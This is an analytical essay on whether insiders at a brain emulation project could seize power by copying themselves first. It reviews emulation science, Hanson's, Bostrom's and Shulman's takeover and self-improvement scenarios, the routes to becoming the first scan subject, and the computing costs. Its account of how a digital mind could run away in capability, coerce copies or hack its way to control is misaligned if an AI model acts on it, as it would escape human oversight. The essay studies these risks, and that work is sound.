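# How insiders at a brain emulation project could seize power by copying themselves first

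## What brain emulation is and where the worry about insiders came from

Brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software would reproduce the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Older writing calls it "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers are still struggling to emulate a worm's. A company, laboratory or state programme that succeeded would have a skilled adult stored as a file, and could run as many copies at once as its computers could support.

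Someone would have to be the first person a brain emulation project copied. The people closest to its scanners, brain files and computers are its own engineers, executives, funders and government overseers (insiders). An insider who went first might for a while have a staff of fast-working duplicates when nobody else had even one. Economists and philosophers have discussed related questions since the 1990s, mostly without asking directly whether an insider could use that head start to seize power. How seriously to take the possibility depends a good deal on what an emulation would be and how far researchers are from building one.

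### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing, at some chosen level of physical detail, the internal causes that produced them in the original. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write new entries in the right style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An insider who hopes to rely on copies needs emulations, because software that merely sounds like the insider may not share the insider's goals.

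The work has three stages. While the brain is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons. Then they map its structure, which with present methods destroys the brain. They chemically fix the dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neuron connects to which. Finally, modellers write equations for how each neuron and each synapse (the contact between two neurons) responds to its inputs, and fit them to the recordings. They then run the network on computers, connected to a real or simulated body.

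Most of what would make emulations strange as people follows from that last stage. A running emulation is a very long list of numbers, such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse. The emulation pauses if the computer stops updating the list, and the project can create a saved state by writing the list to disk. Loading one saved state on a thousand machines produces a thousand copies, which share every memory up to the moment of the save and then diverge as their experiences differ. If the hardware can simulate ten seconds of brain activity in one second, the emulation has a speed factor of 10, meaning it lives ten times as fast as the people around it.

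Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it thinks. In Extropy (1994), a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology, the economist Robin Hanson compared emulation to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows the language can move the program without knowing how it works.

### How far the science has got

The largest complete wiring map to date is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Google and the research campus HHMI Janelia published it in September 2026, eleven months after HHMI Janelia announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The map covers more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

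Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest from a human is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. AI has since reduced the cost of proofreading. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews at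 MIT, gives an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for a mouse map.

The most publicised attempt to turn a brain map into a model came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. The company billed it as the "first multi-behavior brain upload". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published within days of the video, makes much more modest claims. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its input, fires at a threshold and resets. The virtual body came from other researchers, and its walking came from slightly modified controllers that had learned to imitate a fly's gait. The brain model steered these controllers through a handful of output neurons, whereas a real fly has over a thousand, and Eon's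 engineers chose by hand how strongly each one moved the body. The model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects most strongly to the borrowed body. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, points out that the body is so capable that almost any input will look like fly behaviour, and that a random number generator could replace the brain. It wants to test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. It also asks whether the software carries the memories of an individual animal. Eon's does not, so it is a model of flies in general. That gap is decisive for the question of insiders, because a generic human brain would not be a copy of any particular person.

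The brain model used in the demonstration has passed a fairer test. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how the model's builders switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and the activity spread to the neuron that extends the feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between should matter. When experimenters activated those neurons in living flies, only some of the predictions held. So the wiring does account for part of the behaviour. But little of the model comes from measurement, according to the article. The connections and the number of contacts were measured, while another program predicted the chemical type of each synapse and every neuron has the same firing threshold.

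No one has fully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram dates from 1986. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment on the forum LessWrong, calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of any whole animal. BAAIWorm can crawl but cannot learn, because its synapses never change. A human emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories, so it would be of little use to an insider trying to seize power.

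Learning is hard to add to an emulation because the microscopes that can see individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over hours and days in an intact brain. The LessWrong author suspects that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but altered in mood and personality. That would matter a great deal to an insider counting on the copies to stay the same. Recordings of brain activity are also incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, and the closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system.

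Forecasts are correspondingly long. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* treats human emulation as something that will happen, and puts it a few decades off. The LessWrong author expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, and so expects it to arrive before any human emulation. The author thinks the first human emulation would probably take a further year or more, even with superintelligent help. These are rough estimates, made with the help of a language model. News since then has not changed the outlook much. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan, announced that November, to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learns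 to match data in this way is probably closer to simulation than to emulation.

### Mandelbaum's doubt

Some philosophers suspect that more data would not be enough to make emulation work. Emulation was attractive because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, but Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that this works only if there is some level of detail at which the copying can safely stop. Mandelbaum thinks the level enthusiasts have often chosen, the wiring diagram or connectome, is much too coarse. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change what neurons do without altering their connections, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can put someone to sleep or cause hallucinations while probably leaving the connectome unchanged.

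Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond, both bad for emulation. The first is to say that the mind is still a matter of function, but that the functions that count lie below the level of the neuron. A project would then have to capture far more detail, perhaps down to individual molecules, and the engineering looks hopeless for a long time to come. The second is to say that consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains, a view he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, in which case software would have none. Mandelbaum claims only that Block's view has not been ruled out. But wanting something seems to involve feeling something, so an emulation that felt nothing might want nothing, and then it would never act on its own. A billion such emulations would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct.

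The argument about detail is the stronger of these, and the field has largely accepted it. Zanichelli and colleagues list molecular information among the things researchers most often consider necessary, and they consider the lack of neuromodulation (the chemical effects Mandelbaum has in mind) a defect of current models. If Mandelbaum is right, brain emulation will arrive later, possibly much later.

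The argument about whether emulations feel matters less to the question of power than it first appears. Hanson had already observed that a good enough model must act as if it feels, since it acts like the brain it came from, and seizing power requires only the behavior. Software that did nothing would not be an emulation, and no insider would gain from it. Mandelbaum gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will build emulations soon, but much less reason to be relaxed about what would happen if somebody did.

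### From cheap labour to takeover

Hanson's Extropy article, "If Uploads Come First", considers what brain emulation would do to wages. He supposes that writing a human-level AI from scratch stays very hard, that computers keep improving, and that neuroscientists learn to model small pieces of brain well enough to assemble a whole one. In his example, someone offers to lend an emulated contract lawyer the price of the hardware for a copy of herself, which will repay the loan out of its earnings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what is left. Each new copy can reason the same way. Copying stops only when the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of the same person.

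Hanson thought that the first few people scanned might have a strong advantage if scanning a brain cost far more than copying a file, or if hardware had become so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. They would have more experience than latecomers and a proven record. "Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He added that political delays to scanning would make this worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. Hanson already thought it mattered who went first, though his concern was inequality.

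He considered force but was not very worried about it. He argued that most societies contain groups that could take over if they coordinated, yet they hardly ever do. Short people, for example, don't band together to kill tall people, because some of their best friends are tall and because another group, such as blonds, might be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting emulations live, work and borrow among everyone else.

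This is a fair answer for a large and mixed population of emulations. It is weaker for copies of a single person, who, unlike short people, share a lifetime of memories and start with identical aims. Copies that run many times faster than their neighbours would also, in a sense, live apart from them, however well the law treated them. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced technology, took up the question of loyalty among copies in 2010.

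Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) added the takeover itself, in a section called "Take-over by a transcending upload". It again supposes that emulation arrives before human-level AI. An emulation is easier to improve than a brain because its operators can run it faster, give it more computing power or tidy up its design. Past some point the improved mind gets good at improving itself, and each version designs a better one. If this happens suddenly, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else's stays roughly the same. That mind could then invent technologies that nobody could match and, if it wished, stop anyone else from being emulated. The future would reflect the preferences of one possibly selfish person. Bostrom calls such outcomes "shrieks", futures that realise only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. He thought shrieks as a group had substantial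 probability, but he didn't estimate the probability of this one.

Bostrom discusses a takeover by an emulated person separately from the case of a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. An insider who was copied first would share features with both. The insider's power would come from being emulated, but the opportunity would come from a position inside the organisation, as it would for the small group. Bostrom does not ask how the person in his takeover scenario came to be scanned.

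The argument for a runaway also has a weakness. It requires an emulation that can redesign its own mind, yet emulation was appealing because nobody would need to understand the mind to copy it. It is easy to imagine an emulation running faster but harder to imagine it with a better design. Hanson placed substantial changes to the mind at the end of the era of emulations, when people had worked out how brains are organised.

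In a 2008 dispute with Hanson over how far a first project could pull ahead, Shulman avoided this difficulty by shifting attention from a lone emulation to a project that copies its own staff. Such a project needs more and faster copies of the engineers it already has, not a genius that rewrites itself. The copies can work on the next improvement while rivals are still trying to get a first emulation to run. This shift also draws attention to insiders, because someone on the staff decides whose saved state the machines load.

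Hanson and Bostrom both assumed emulation would arrive before human-level AI, but most of the evidence now points to the opposite order. If AI does come first, an insider's copies would start work in a world that already had capable AI workers, so their head start would probably give them less of an advantage.

Little has been written about this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and their survey leaves out ethical and social questions. The LessWrong assessment covers only whether emulation could make the arrival of AI safer, and leaves out most of the ways it might do harm. No published study appears to be devoted to insiders who copy themselves first. Anyone making the case has to draw on related work, chiefly the economics of copied workers, the theory of existential risk, and recent analyses of how people inside AI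 companies might seize power.

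## How an insider could come to be scanned first

Different people would control each stage between a living brain and a running copy, from the leaders who choose a subject to the staff who look after the stored files. Some of these positions would help an insider much more than others.

### From a living brain to a running copy

The project's leaders would normally choose the subject, and an ethics board could refuse their choice. No emulation project has faced this decision, but geneticists faced a similar one in the 1990s, when they had to decide whose DNA to read first. In August 1996 the two agencies behind the American genome effort advised researchers to use several donors, let them decide without pressure whether to take part, and protect their privacy, according to Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996). The agencies meant this advice to supplement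 the federal rules on research subjects, as they explained in the U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*.

Insiders had already become subjects by then. That summer, researchers noticed that almost all the DNA they were about to sequence came from four people. They knew who at least two of them were, because those donors worked at two of the laboratories involved, according to the National Academies' *Privacy Issues in Biomedical and Clinical Research* (1998). The laboratory staff may have become donors simply because they were nearby, without anyone planning it.

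Craig Venter, the head of Celera Genomics, the private rival to the public genome project, chose himself to be sequenced. Celera's scientific advisers had approved an anonymous selection process (Nicholas Wade, New York Times, *The head of the human genome team gave up privacy*). Officially, the company would draw a donor at random from a pool of 20, but Venter later admitted that he had pushed his own genome through (Techdirt, *Celera Genome Is Craig Venter's*, 2002). While he still ran the company, he had declined to comment on a rumour that he was one of its subjects (Steinberg, *Venter Reveals Sequels to Sequencing*). He said he did it out of curiosity (Progress Educational Trust, *Venter claims human genome is his own*). He was the main subject, but the published sequence combined DNA from five people (J. Craig Venter Institute, *First individual diploid human genome published*).

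Venter gave up nothing by supplying his DNA and gained no power from it, so the comparison is loose. Still, the head of a project overrode a selection rule that his own advisers had approved, and he didn't confirm it until two years after Celera announced its result. Most scientists reacted with amusement or indifference. The source of an emulation would be harder to keep anonymous, since the emulation would know its own name.

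Scanning comes next, and the laboratory directors and the owners of the equipment make the decisions at this stage. The size of the job limits what an insider can do alone and rules out a secret scan after hours. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, the researcher known as davidad estimates the equipment needed for one method. Technicians would expand the brain tissue elevenfold in every direction so that ordinary light could pick out fine detail. This would turn 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain and spinal cord into about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging that volume in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-rays from particle accelerators might do the job in the same time with about $3 billion in imaging equipment, and a specialist who joined the discussion hopes to cut the imaging to a single year.

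The modellers then decide when a program is good enough to count as a person, and whose scan to work on first. This gives an engineer real influence, though much of it would be used on emulations that fail. Hanson warned in Extropy that models that got something like the hormonal control of emotion slightly wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The first brain scanned may therefore yield nothing useful, so an insider who wants power needs to be the first person whose emulation works.

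Whoever controls the computing budget decides on the first run. James Miller, an economist who joined the 2008 dispute between Hanson and Shulman, imagined a group with $300 million renting off-peak time on about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, just long enough to prove that its emulation worked (in Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). He guessed that the emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue estimated that the hardware for one emulation would cost about $30 billion, using chips that are now several generations old. Both figures are guesses, but if either is right, an insider would need other people's consent to start even one copy.

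Once the emulation exists as a saved file and computing gets cheaper, nobody needs a scanner or an ethics board any longer to run it again. The people who administer the storage and servers decide whether to load it, and they may be quite junior. Hanson warned in 1994 that if thieves stole a single copy of someone, millions of copies of that person might be tortured into working as slaves.

### With permission, without it, or with somebody else's brain

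An insider could end up with a private workforce in three different ways, and the stages above make some much easier than others.

The project might choose the insider openly, which looks like the most plausible route. Suppose it scans one of its engineers and approves twenty copies for research. Besides doing the research, the copies start others that nobody approved, or spend part of their time on the engineer's own plans. They remember everything the engineer knew about how the system works. The insider doesn't need to hide the scan or the hardware, because the project wanted both. Any abuse begins after the formal approvals, and the engineer may not have formed any bad intention before then, so interviews beforehand might reveal very little.

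An insider might instead arrange a scan without authority. Equipment on the scale davidad describes would make a secret scan close to impossible, so the realistic version resembles Venter's case, in that the project runs a scan it has approved but a powerful person changes whose brain is scanned. Hanson thought covert scanning and copying might happen even under a world government that had banned them. But that would require cheap and widespread scanners, and by then other people would probably have emulations too.

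The third way is to run extra copies of somebody the project has already scanned. The insider stays alive and unscanned, and needs only to control the files or the computers. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that an emulation whose outlook has shifted can be restarted from disk, and that "Big Brother could do this" to keep someone's goals from changing. She also suggests that copies of a single person could take over by economic means or by hacking.

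The drawback is that these are copies of someone else, with that person's aims, so the insider would have to persuade, deceive or force them. In an Econlib post (2016) about whether employers would enslave emulations, the economist Bryan Caplan described how force might work. An employer could start a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives to find out what the person can really do, and then threaten every later copy with pain for falling short. Anyone who held the file could use the same method. It is less clear whether frightened copies would help someone seize power, since that work involves a good deal of trust.

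These routes can also combine. If the project copies its own system engineers, the copies may come to administer the computers they run on.

### What each kind of insider brings

A project's engineers have the best reason to expect an invitation to be scanned. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman considers the point at which running an emulation costs less than the wage it could earn. To improve its software further, the project needs skilled people who know its particular design, and outsiders take time to find and train. A copy of one of its own engineers already knows most of the design and can study the rest at high speed. The project can then duplicate that copy many times. Copying staff is now cheaper than hiring, and computing hardware is the limit on progress. Shulman uses this in an argument about runaway growth, but the point about who gets copied holds even if growth is modest.

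Hanson replied that Shulman had muddled the costs. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a copied engineer costs $50 an hour to run and an outside firm would pay $200 for the same hour. Using the copy in-house then costs the project $200, because that is the income it gives up. On this view, cheap emulations make the project richer but give it no special reason to spend that wealth on more research by its own copies. Shulman answered that selling the technology would end the project's monopoly on it, so even a purely commercial project would gain by delaying sales for a while to improve its product. Shulman's argument seems stronger here. An engineer who knows the project's code is worth more inside the project than to anyone outside it. And in Hanson's own account, the leading project's main task between its first working emulation and its first sale is to make the emulation cheaper, which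 is engineering work.

If a scan takes between one and ten years, the copied engineer would wake up that far behind on the project, a complication neither of them raises. Running fast would help the copy catch up, but it would start with out-of-date knowledge of the project and a lot to read.

Executives have an advantage because they set the rules for choosing the project's subjects and, like Venter, can ignore them. They may not need to be scanned first themselves. Shulman suggested that a chief executive who understood what emulations would do to the economy might worry about surviving their release, and would also see that emulations able to act together as a cartel would earn much more. He gave the chief executive's "close friends/family" as an example of suitable subjects, whose friendship and shared values the project would test again after scanning.

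Funders decide whether the machines get built and switched on, and could ask to be among the first scanned in return. Shulman imagined a project secretly asking a few dozen billionaires and company heads for server time, and promising them "the Moon" or blackmailing them. He also noted that if the project succeeded, its creditors could no longer enforce repayment in court and would have to rely on its honour. A funder who foresaw this might reasonably prefer being copied to owning shares.

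Government officials can take over the project. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands. In the state programme he describes, the government scans only a small group of people picked for intelligence, expertise and loyalty, and then gives their copies whole server farms. An official probably has few of the skills that such a programme needs and so would be unlikely to be scanned first, but somebody in government would choose the subjects and decide what counted as loyalty.

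### Whom a project would choose

Hanson accepted very little of this. He argued that a project that mainly sought profit would choose people for their sanity as emulations and their ability to earn high wages, and that such people "are unlikely to be pathologically loyal". He pointed to twins who fight and ideologues who split into factions. His later book *The Age of Em* takes the same view of an entire economy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, to supply its minds, and most of them to be among the most productive people alive.

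Shulman called the assumption about profit "a big if". He argued that emulations would upset the military balance and leave most people unable to earn a living, so governments would step in and would want loyalty. Hanson compared these comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible, and Miller said he did.

Caplan offered a third answer in another 2016 post, for Econlib. He suggested that a project able to choose a handful of people out of billions would pick the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve their employers without complaint.

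By 2010 Shulman had moved towards a compromise. He wrote in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that the best candidates would probably combine productivity, certain values, and certain views about what makes someone the same person over time.

Much of the disagreement is about when the people to be scanned are chosen. Hanson's argument is strongest once several firms are selling emulations, because customers will pay for good lawyers and programmers and won't care whose friends they are. Before the first sale there are no customers, so the few people inside the project who choose can use whatever criteria they like. Those early months or years are the ones that matter for an insider, and Shulman's account of them is more convincing, at least for a project that expects its technology to change who holds power. A project that expects only to get rich might well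 choose as Hanson says.

The selection criterion also affects which insider to worry about. Selecting for talent favours engineers who are themselves scanned first. Selecting for loyalty could favour a chief executive's friends, giving the chief executive a staff of loyal copies without being scanned. Caplan's docile workaholics would be unlikely to plot on their own, but they might obey whoever had taken control of their files. Choosing harmless subjects would therefore guard against a subject seizing power, but could make it easier for an administrator to do so.

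### The price of going first

Being scanned may not be the privilege that the discussion so far has assumed. Present methods would kill the subject, and the resulting emulation might not work. Even davidad doubts that any process he knows of would produce an emulation able to learn.

Commenters on the LessWrong dialogue disagreed about who would volunteer to be scanned. One expected few volunteers, and thought any who came forward would be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others answered that astronauts and mountaineers accept terrible odds, and that many sane people value something above their own survival. The sceptic replied that space flight does not carry a 100 per cent chance of death followed by an uncertain resurrection, probably with a damaged mind. The sceptic added that the project needs people who can do useful work, which shrinks the pool further. This last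 point seems right. If only fanatics volunteer, that is a reason to worry, because the technology would multiply them.

People who are already dying have the least to lose from a scan that kills them. One commenter said they would probably volunteer if cancer were going to kill them within weeks. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early subjects might be cryonics patients, if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get. These are people whose bodies are stored at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of later revival. An ethics board that would never let a healthy engineer die for the project might accept a donor who was dying or already dead. Old people also have less to lose, but a project may not want them. According to the Future of Life Institute, people too old to be useful as emulations end up on the sidelines in Hanson's later scenario. Among insiders, the people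 with the most useful skills are often young engineers, who could lose decades of life. An ageing founder or a terminally ill investor has less to lose and more authority to insist on being scanned.

People who believe that a copy is a continuation of themselves would see the scan as closer to surgery than to death. Such people are not rare. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

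Even for them, going first means losing the influence that comes with their job, which matters especially to anyone who wants power. A chief executive killed by the scan can no longer sign orders, dismiss rivals or protect a file. Colleagues will decide whether to finish the model, when to run it and whether to make a second copy, and they will have a year or more to reconsider. An insider could put off the scan until the method had worked on somebody else. But Hanson doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. If he is right, the project may have lost its lead by the time an insider has waited for proof and then spent a year in the imaging queue. Destructive scanning therefore especially discourages insiders who act alone. It does much less to stop an insider whose trusted allies stay alive, and nothing to stop one who runs copies of somebody else.

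A scan that left the brain unharmed would remove most of this protection. The insider could keep their job and authority while the copies worked, and could try again if the emulation failed. Ambitious people in good health would volunteer, and an unauthorised scan would be easier to hide because nobody would go missing. No such method is in sight. One commenter who had studied the patents of Openwater, a company developing infrared brain imaging, judged that even making today's hospital scans cheap and widely available would bring emulation no closer. The first subjects will probably have to die to be scanned, unless a harmless method is developed before a destructive one.

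## What speed and copying would give one insider

An insider with a working emulation could use computing power to run either more copies or faster ones. If the cost of running a copy rises in proportion to its speed, the budget looks like this:

copies × speed factor ≤ total computing power ÷ computing power for one emulation at human speed

An insider with enough hardware to run 10,000 emulations at human speed could instead run 100 copies at 100 times human speed, or anything in between. With a one-year lead, each of the 100 fast copies would live through a century before anyone else had a working emulation. Either way, the copies would do 10,000 years of work between them, about as much as a company with 10,000 employees does in a year. Unlike a company, the whole workforce would be copies of one person, who could switch from many copies at human speed to a few much faster ones in the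 time it takes to restart the machines.

### Speed, numbers and waiting

Speed helps most when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in finding a fault in a program, proving a theorem or learning a subject. Ten thousand people can't read a textbook any faster than one person. Speed also helps with deadlines, since a copy running at 100 times human speed has about four days to prepare for a meeting an hour away.

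Having many copies helps when the work splits into separate pieces, such as checking a large body of code or watching thousands of servers. It also helps with talking to ordinary people, who answer at human speed. A copy running at 100 times human speed that phoned an official would experience each minute of the reply as an hour and forty minutes. An insider who needed to persuade a thousand people would do better with a thousand slow copies than with one fast one.

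Speed and copying combine well in training because only one copy has to study, as Shulman notes in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. If a subject needs five years of study, one copy at speed 100 would finish in 18 days, using one per cent of the capacity in the example above. The project would then save its state and start 10,000 trained copies. A human organisation has to train each recruit for the full five years. But if the original student misunderstood something, all 10,000 copies would share the mistake.

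Some work depends on physical processes that copies can't speed up by thinking faster. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the chemical preparation of a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. To a copy at speed 100, a two-month wait feels like almost 17 years. If a research project takes a person ten months of thinking and two months in the laboratory, a copy at speed 100 would finish the thinking in three days but still need the two months in the laboratory. Raising the speed to 1,000 would save less than three more days.

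The ability to run fast copies would favour whoever is emulated first. Most of the work of improving the emulation software is done on computers, so fast copies could make rapid progress on it. Adding a second person means preparing and imaging another brain, which fast copies could speed up much less. For some time, then, it would be far easier for the project to run more copies of its first subject than to emulate anyone else.

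### Shulman's growth model

An insider's copies could also work on making copies cheaper, and so enlarge the budget. Shulman described this loop in 2008 with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people or emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing available to the project, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

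ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of emulated researchers at work. As they learn more, each copy needs less hardware, so the same machines can run more researchers, who together learn even faster.

Shulman gave no figures, but we can assume some. Let efficiency be proportional to s to the power b, so that one per cent more knowledge brings roughly b per cent more efficiency. Suppose the project succeeds after 10,000 researcher-years of work (for example, 1,000 people for ten years) and its hardware can then run 10,000 emulated researchers. The results depend heavily on b.

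| b | First doubling of knowledge | Second doubling | Emulated researchers after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 15,000 |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 27,000 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 80,000 |

If b is 1, knowledge doubles every 8.3 months for as long as the formula holds, or every 25 days if the project has ten times the hardware. If b is 0.5, returns diminish, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If b is 1.5, the doublings speed up, and after exactly two years the formula gives an infinite number of researchers. No real machine could run them, so the formula must fail before then.

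Shulman claimed that knowledge would double steadily only if efficiency were "a very specific function" of knowledge, and a different function for each amount of hardware. He concluded that growth would tend either to slow to a crawl or to explode. The algebra supports only part of the claim. Steady doubling means that knowledge, s, grows at a rate ds/dt equal to g × s for some constant g, so efficiency, e(s), must equal (g/h) × s, where h is the amount of hardware. If knowledge has to double exactly every twelve months, g is fixed and the function must change whenever h changes. But if any steady rate will do, efficiency proportional to knowledge gives steady doubling on any amount of hardware, and more hardware only shortens the doubling time.

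In this model, ten times the hardware only makes everything happen ten times sooner. It cannot turn diminishing returns into an explosion, although Shulman's summary suggests that a large enough hardware base would. He still had good reason to worry about hardware, because more of it allows more growth before a lead ends. With b at 0.5, a one-year lead multiplies the number of emulated researchers by 1.5. Starting with ten times the hardware, the same lead multiplies it by six, even though returns are still diminishing.

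Nobody has measured b, and it probably would not stay constant. Hanson expected engineers to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, after which further gains would quickly become hard to find, so b would start high and then fall. Yudkowsky doubted that the early savings would be easy. He thought it a very strong claim that someone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and argued that anyone who could do so without driving the emulation mad could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. That is a good reason to expect large savings early on, but the project can remove the unnecessary detail only once.

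The model also treats all researcher-years as equal. Shulman pictured a large workforce of carefully chosen people. Ten thousand copies of a single insider would start with the same training and habits of thought, and many would probably try the same ideas in the same order. They could study different subjects and divide up the work, but they would probably still get less done in their first year than 10,000 different researchers would.

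### What one emulation would cost to run

These examples start with enough hardware for 10,000 emulations. Miller's $3 billion of rented hardware would run one, at a tenth of human speed, so his thousand hours of computing at $3 million an hour would produce 100 hours of thought. That emulation would experience only 37 days during a one-year lead, so an insider who died being scanned to create it would have been more useful alive.

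A success like that would also warn everyone else. Miller expected people to see immediately that falling computer prices would eventually make emulations cheap, and he suspected that governments would put trillions into their own projects. The insider would face these rivals years before having even one copy that could keep up with a human colleague.

In their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) were more hopeful about speed. They expected even early emulations to run close to real time, though limited computing would restrict how long each run could last. The largest attempts so far have been closer to what Miller describes. The LessWrong assessment mentions a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran at about 1/120 of real time on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips also used to train and run AI).

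The amount of computing an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing speed required at several levels of detail, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). They then projected past trends in computer prices to find the earliest year when a given budget would buy enough. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, picks out the three levels that the roadmap's workshop participants found most plausible. In the table, the earlier year in each range comes from supercomputer trends and the later one from ordinary computers.

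| What the model tracks | FLOPS | Earliest year on $1 million | Earliest year on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| Chemical state of each part as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |

A computer that could run ten million copies at the first level could run only one at the third. An insider's prospects therefore depend heavily on which level emulation requires, and neuroscience has not yet determined that.

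The more detailed of the two reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed in 2025 needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's middle estimate, although both models track the electrical state of parts of neurons. Much of the difference comes from the assumed number of parts. The roadmap divided the brain into 10¹⁵, whereas the 2025 model gives each neuron only five, or about 4 × 10¹¹ in all. The 2025 model also uses much simpler equations for the synapses and leaves out long-term learning.

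The 2025 report compares this figure with Colossus, a data centre built by the AI company xAI, which it puts at roughly 100 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. That would be enough to run about seven human-speed emulations. The LessWrong assessment objects that Colossus can reach this peak only on circuits designed for the dense arithmetic of AI models, and brain simulation can't use those circuits. On the circuits it can use, a straightforward program would need about 209,000 H100s, a common AI chip, to run one emulation.

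Better programming would reduce that. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can update a synapse when a signal arrives instead of 10,000 times a second. According to the assessment, memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse even when it is inactive. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains. The assessment's final estimate, which does include learning, is that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. Its central figure is 20,000, which would rent for about $40,000 an hour.

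The central estimate is 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, so a data centre with a million could hold 50. The assessment puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations. One per cent of that stock would hold 20. These numbers are rough, because a language model drafted most of the appendix behind them and the central estimate depends on engineers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model.

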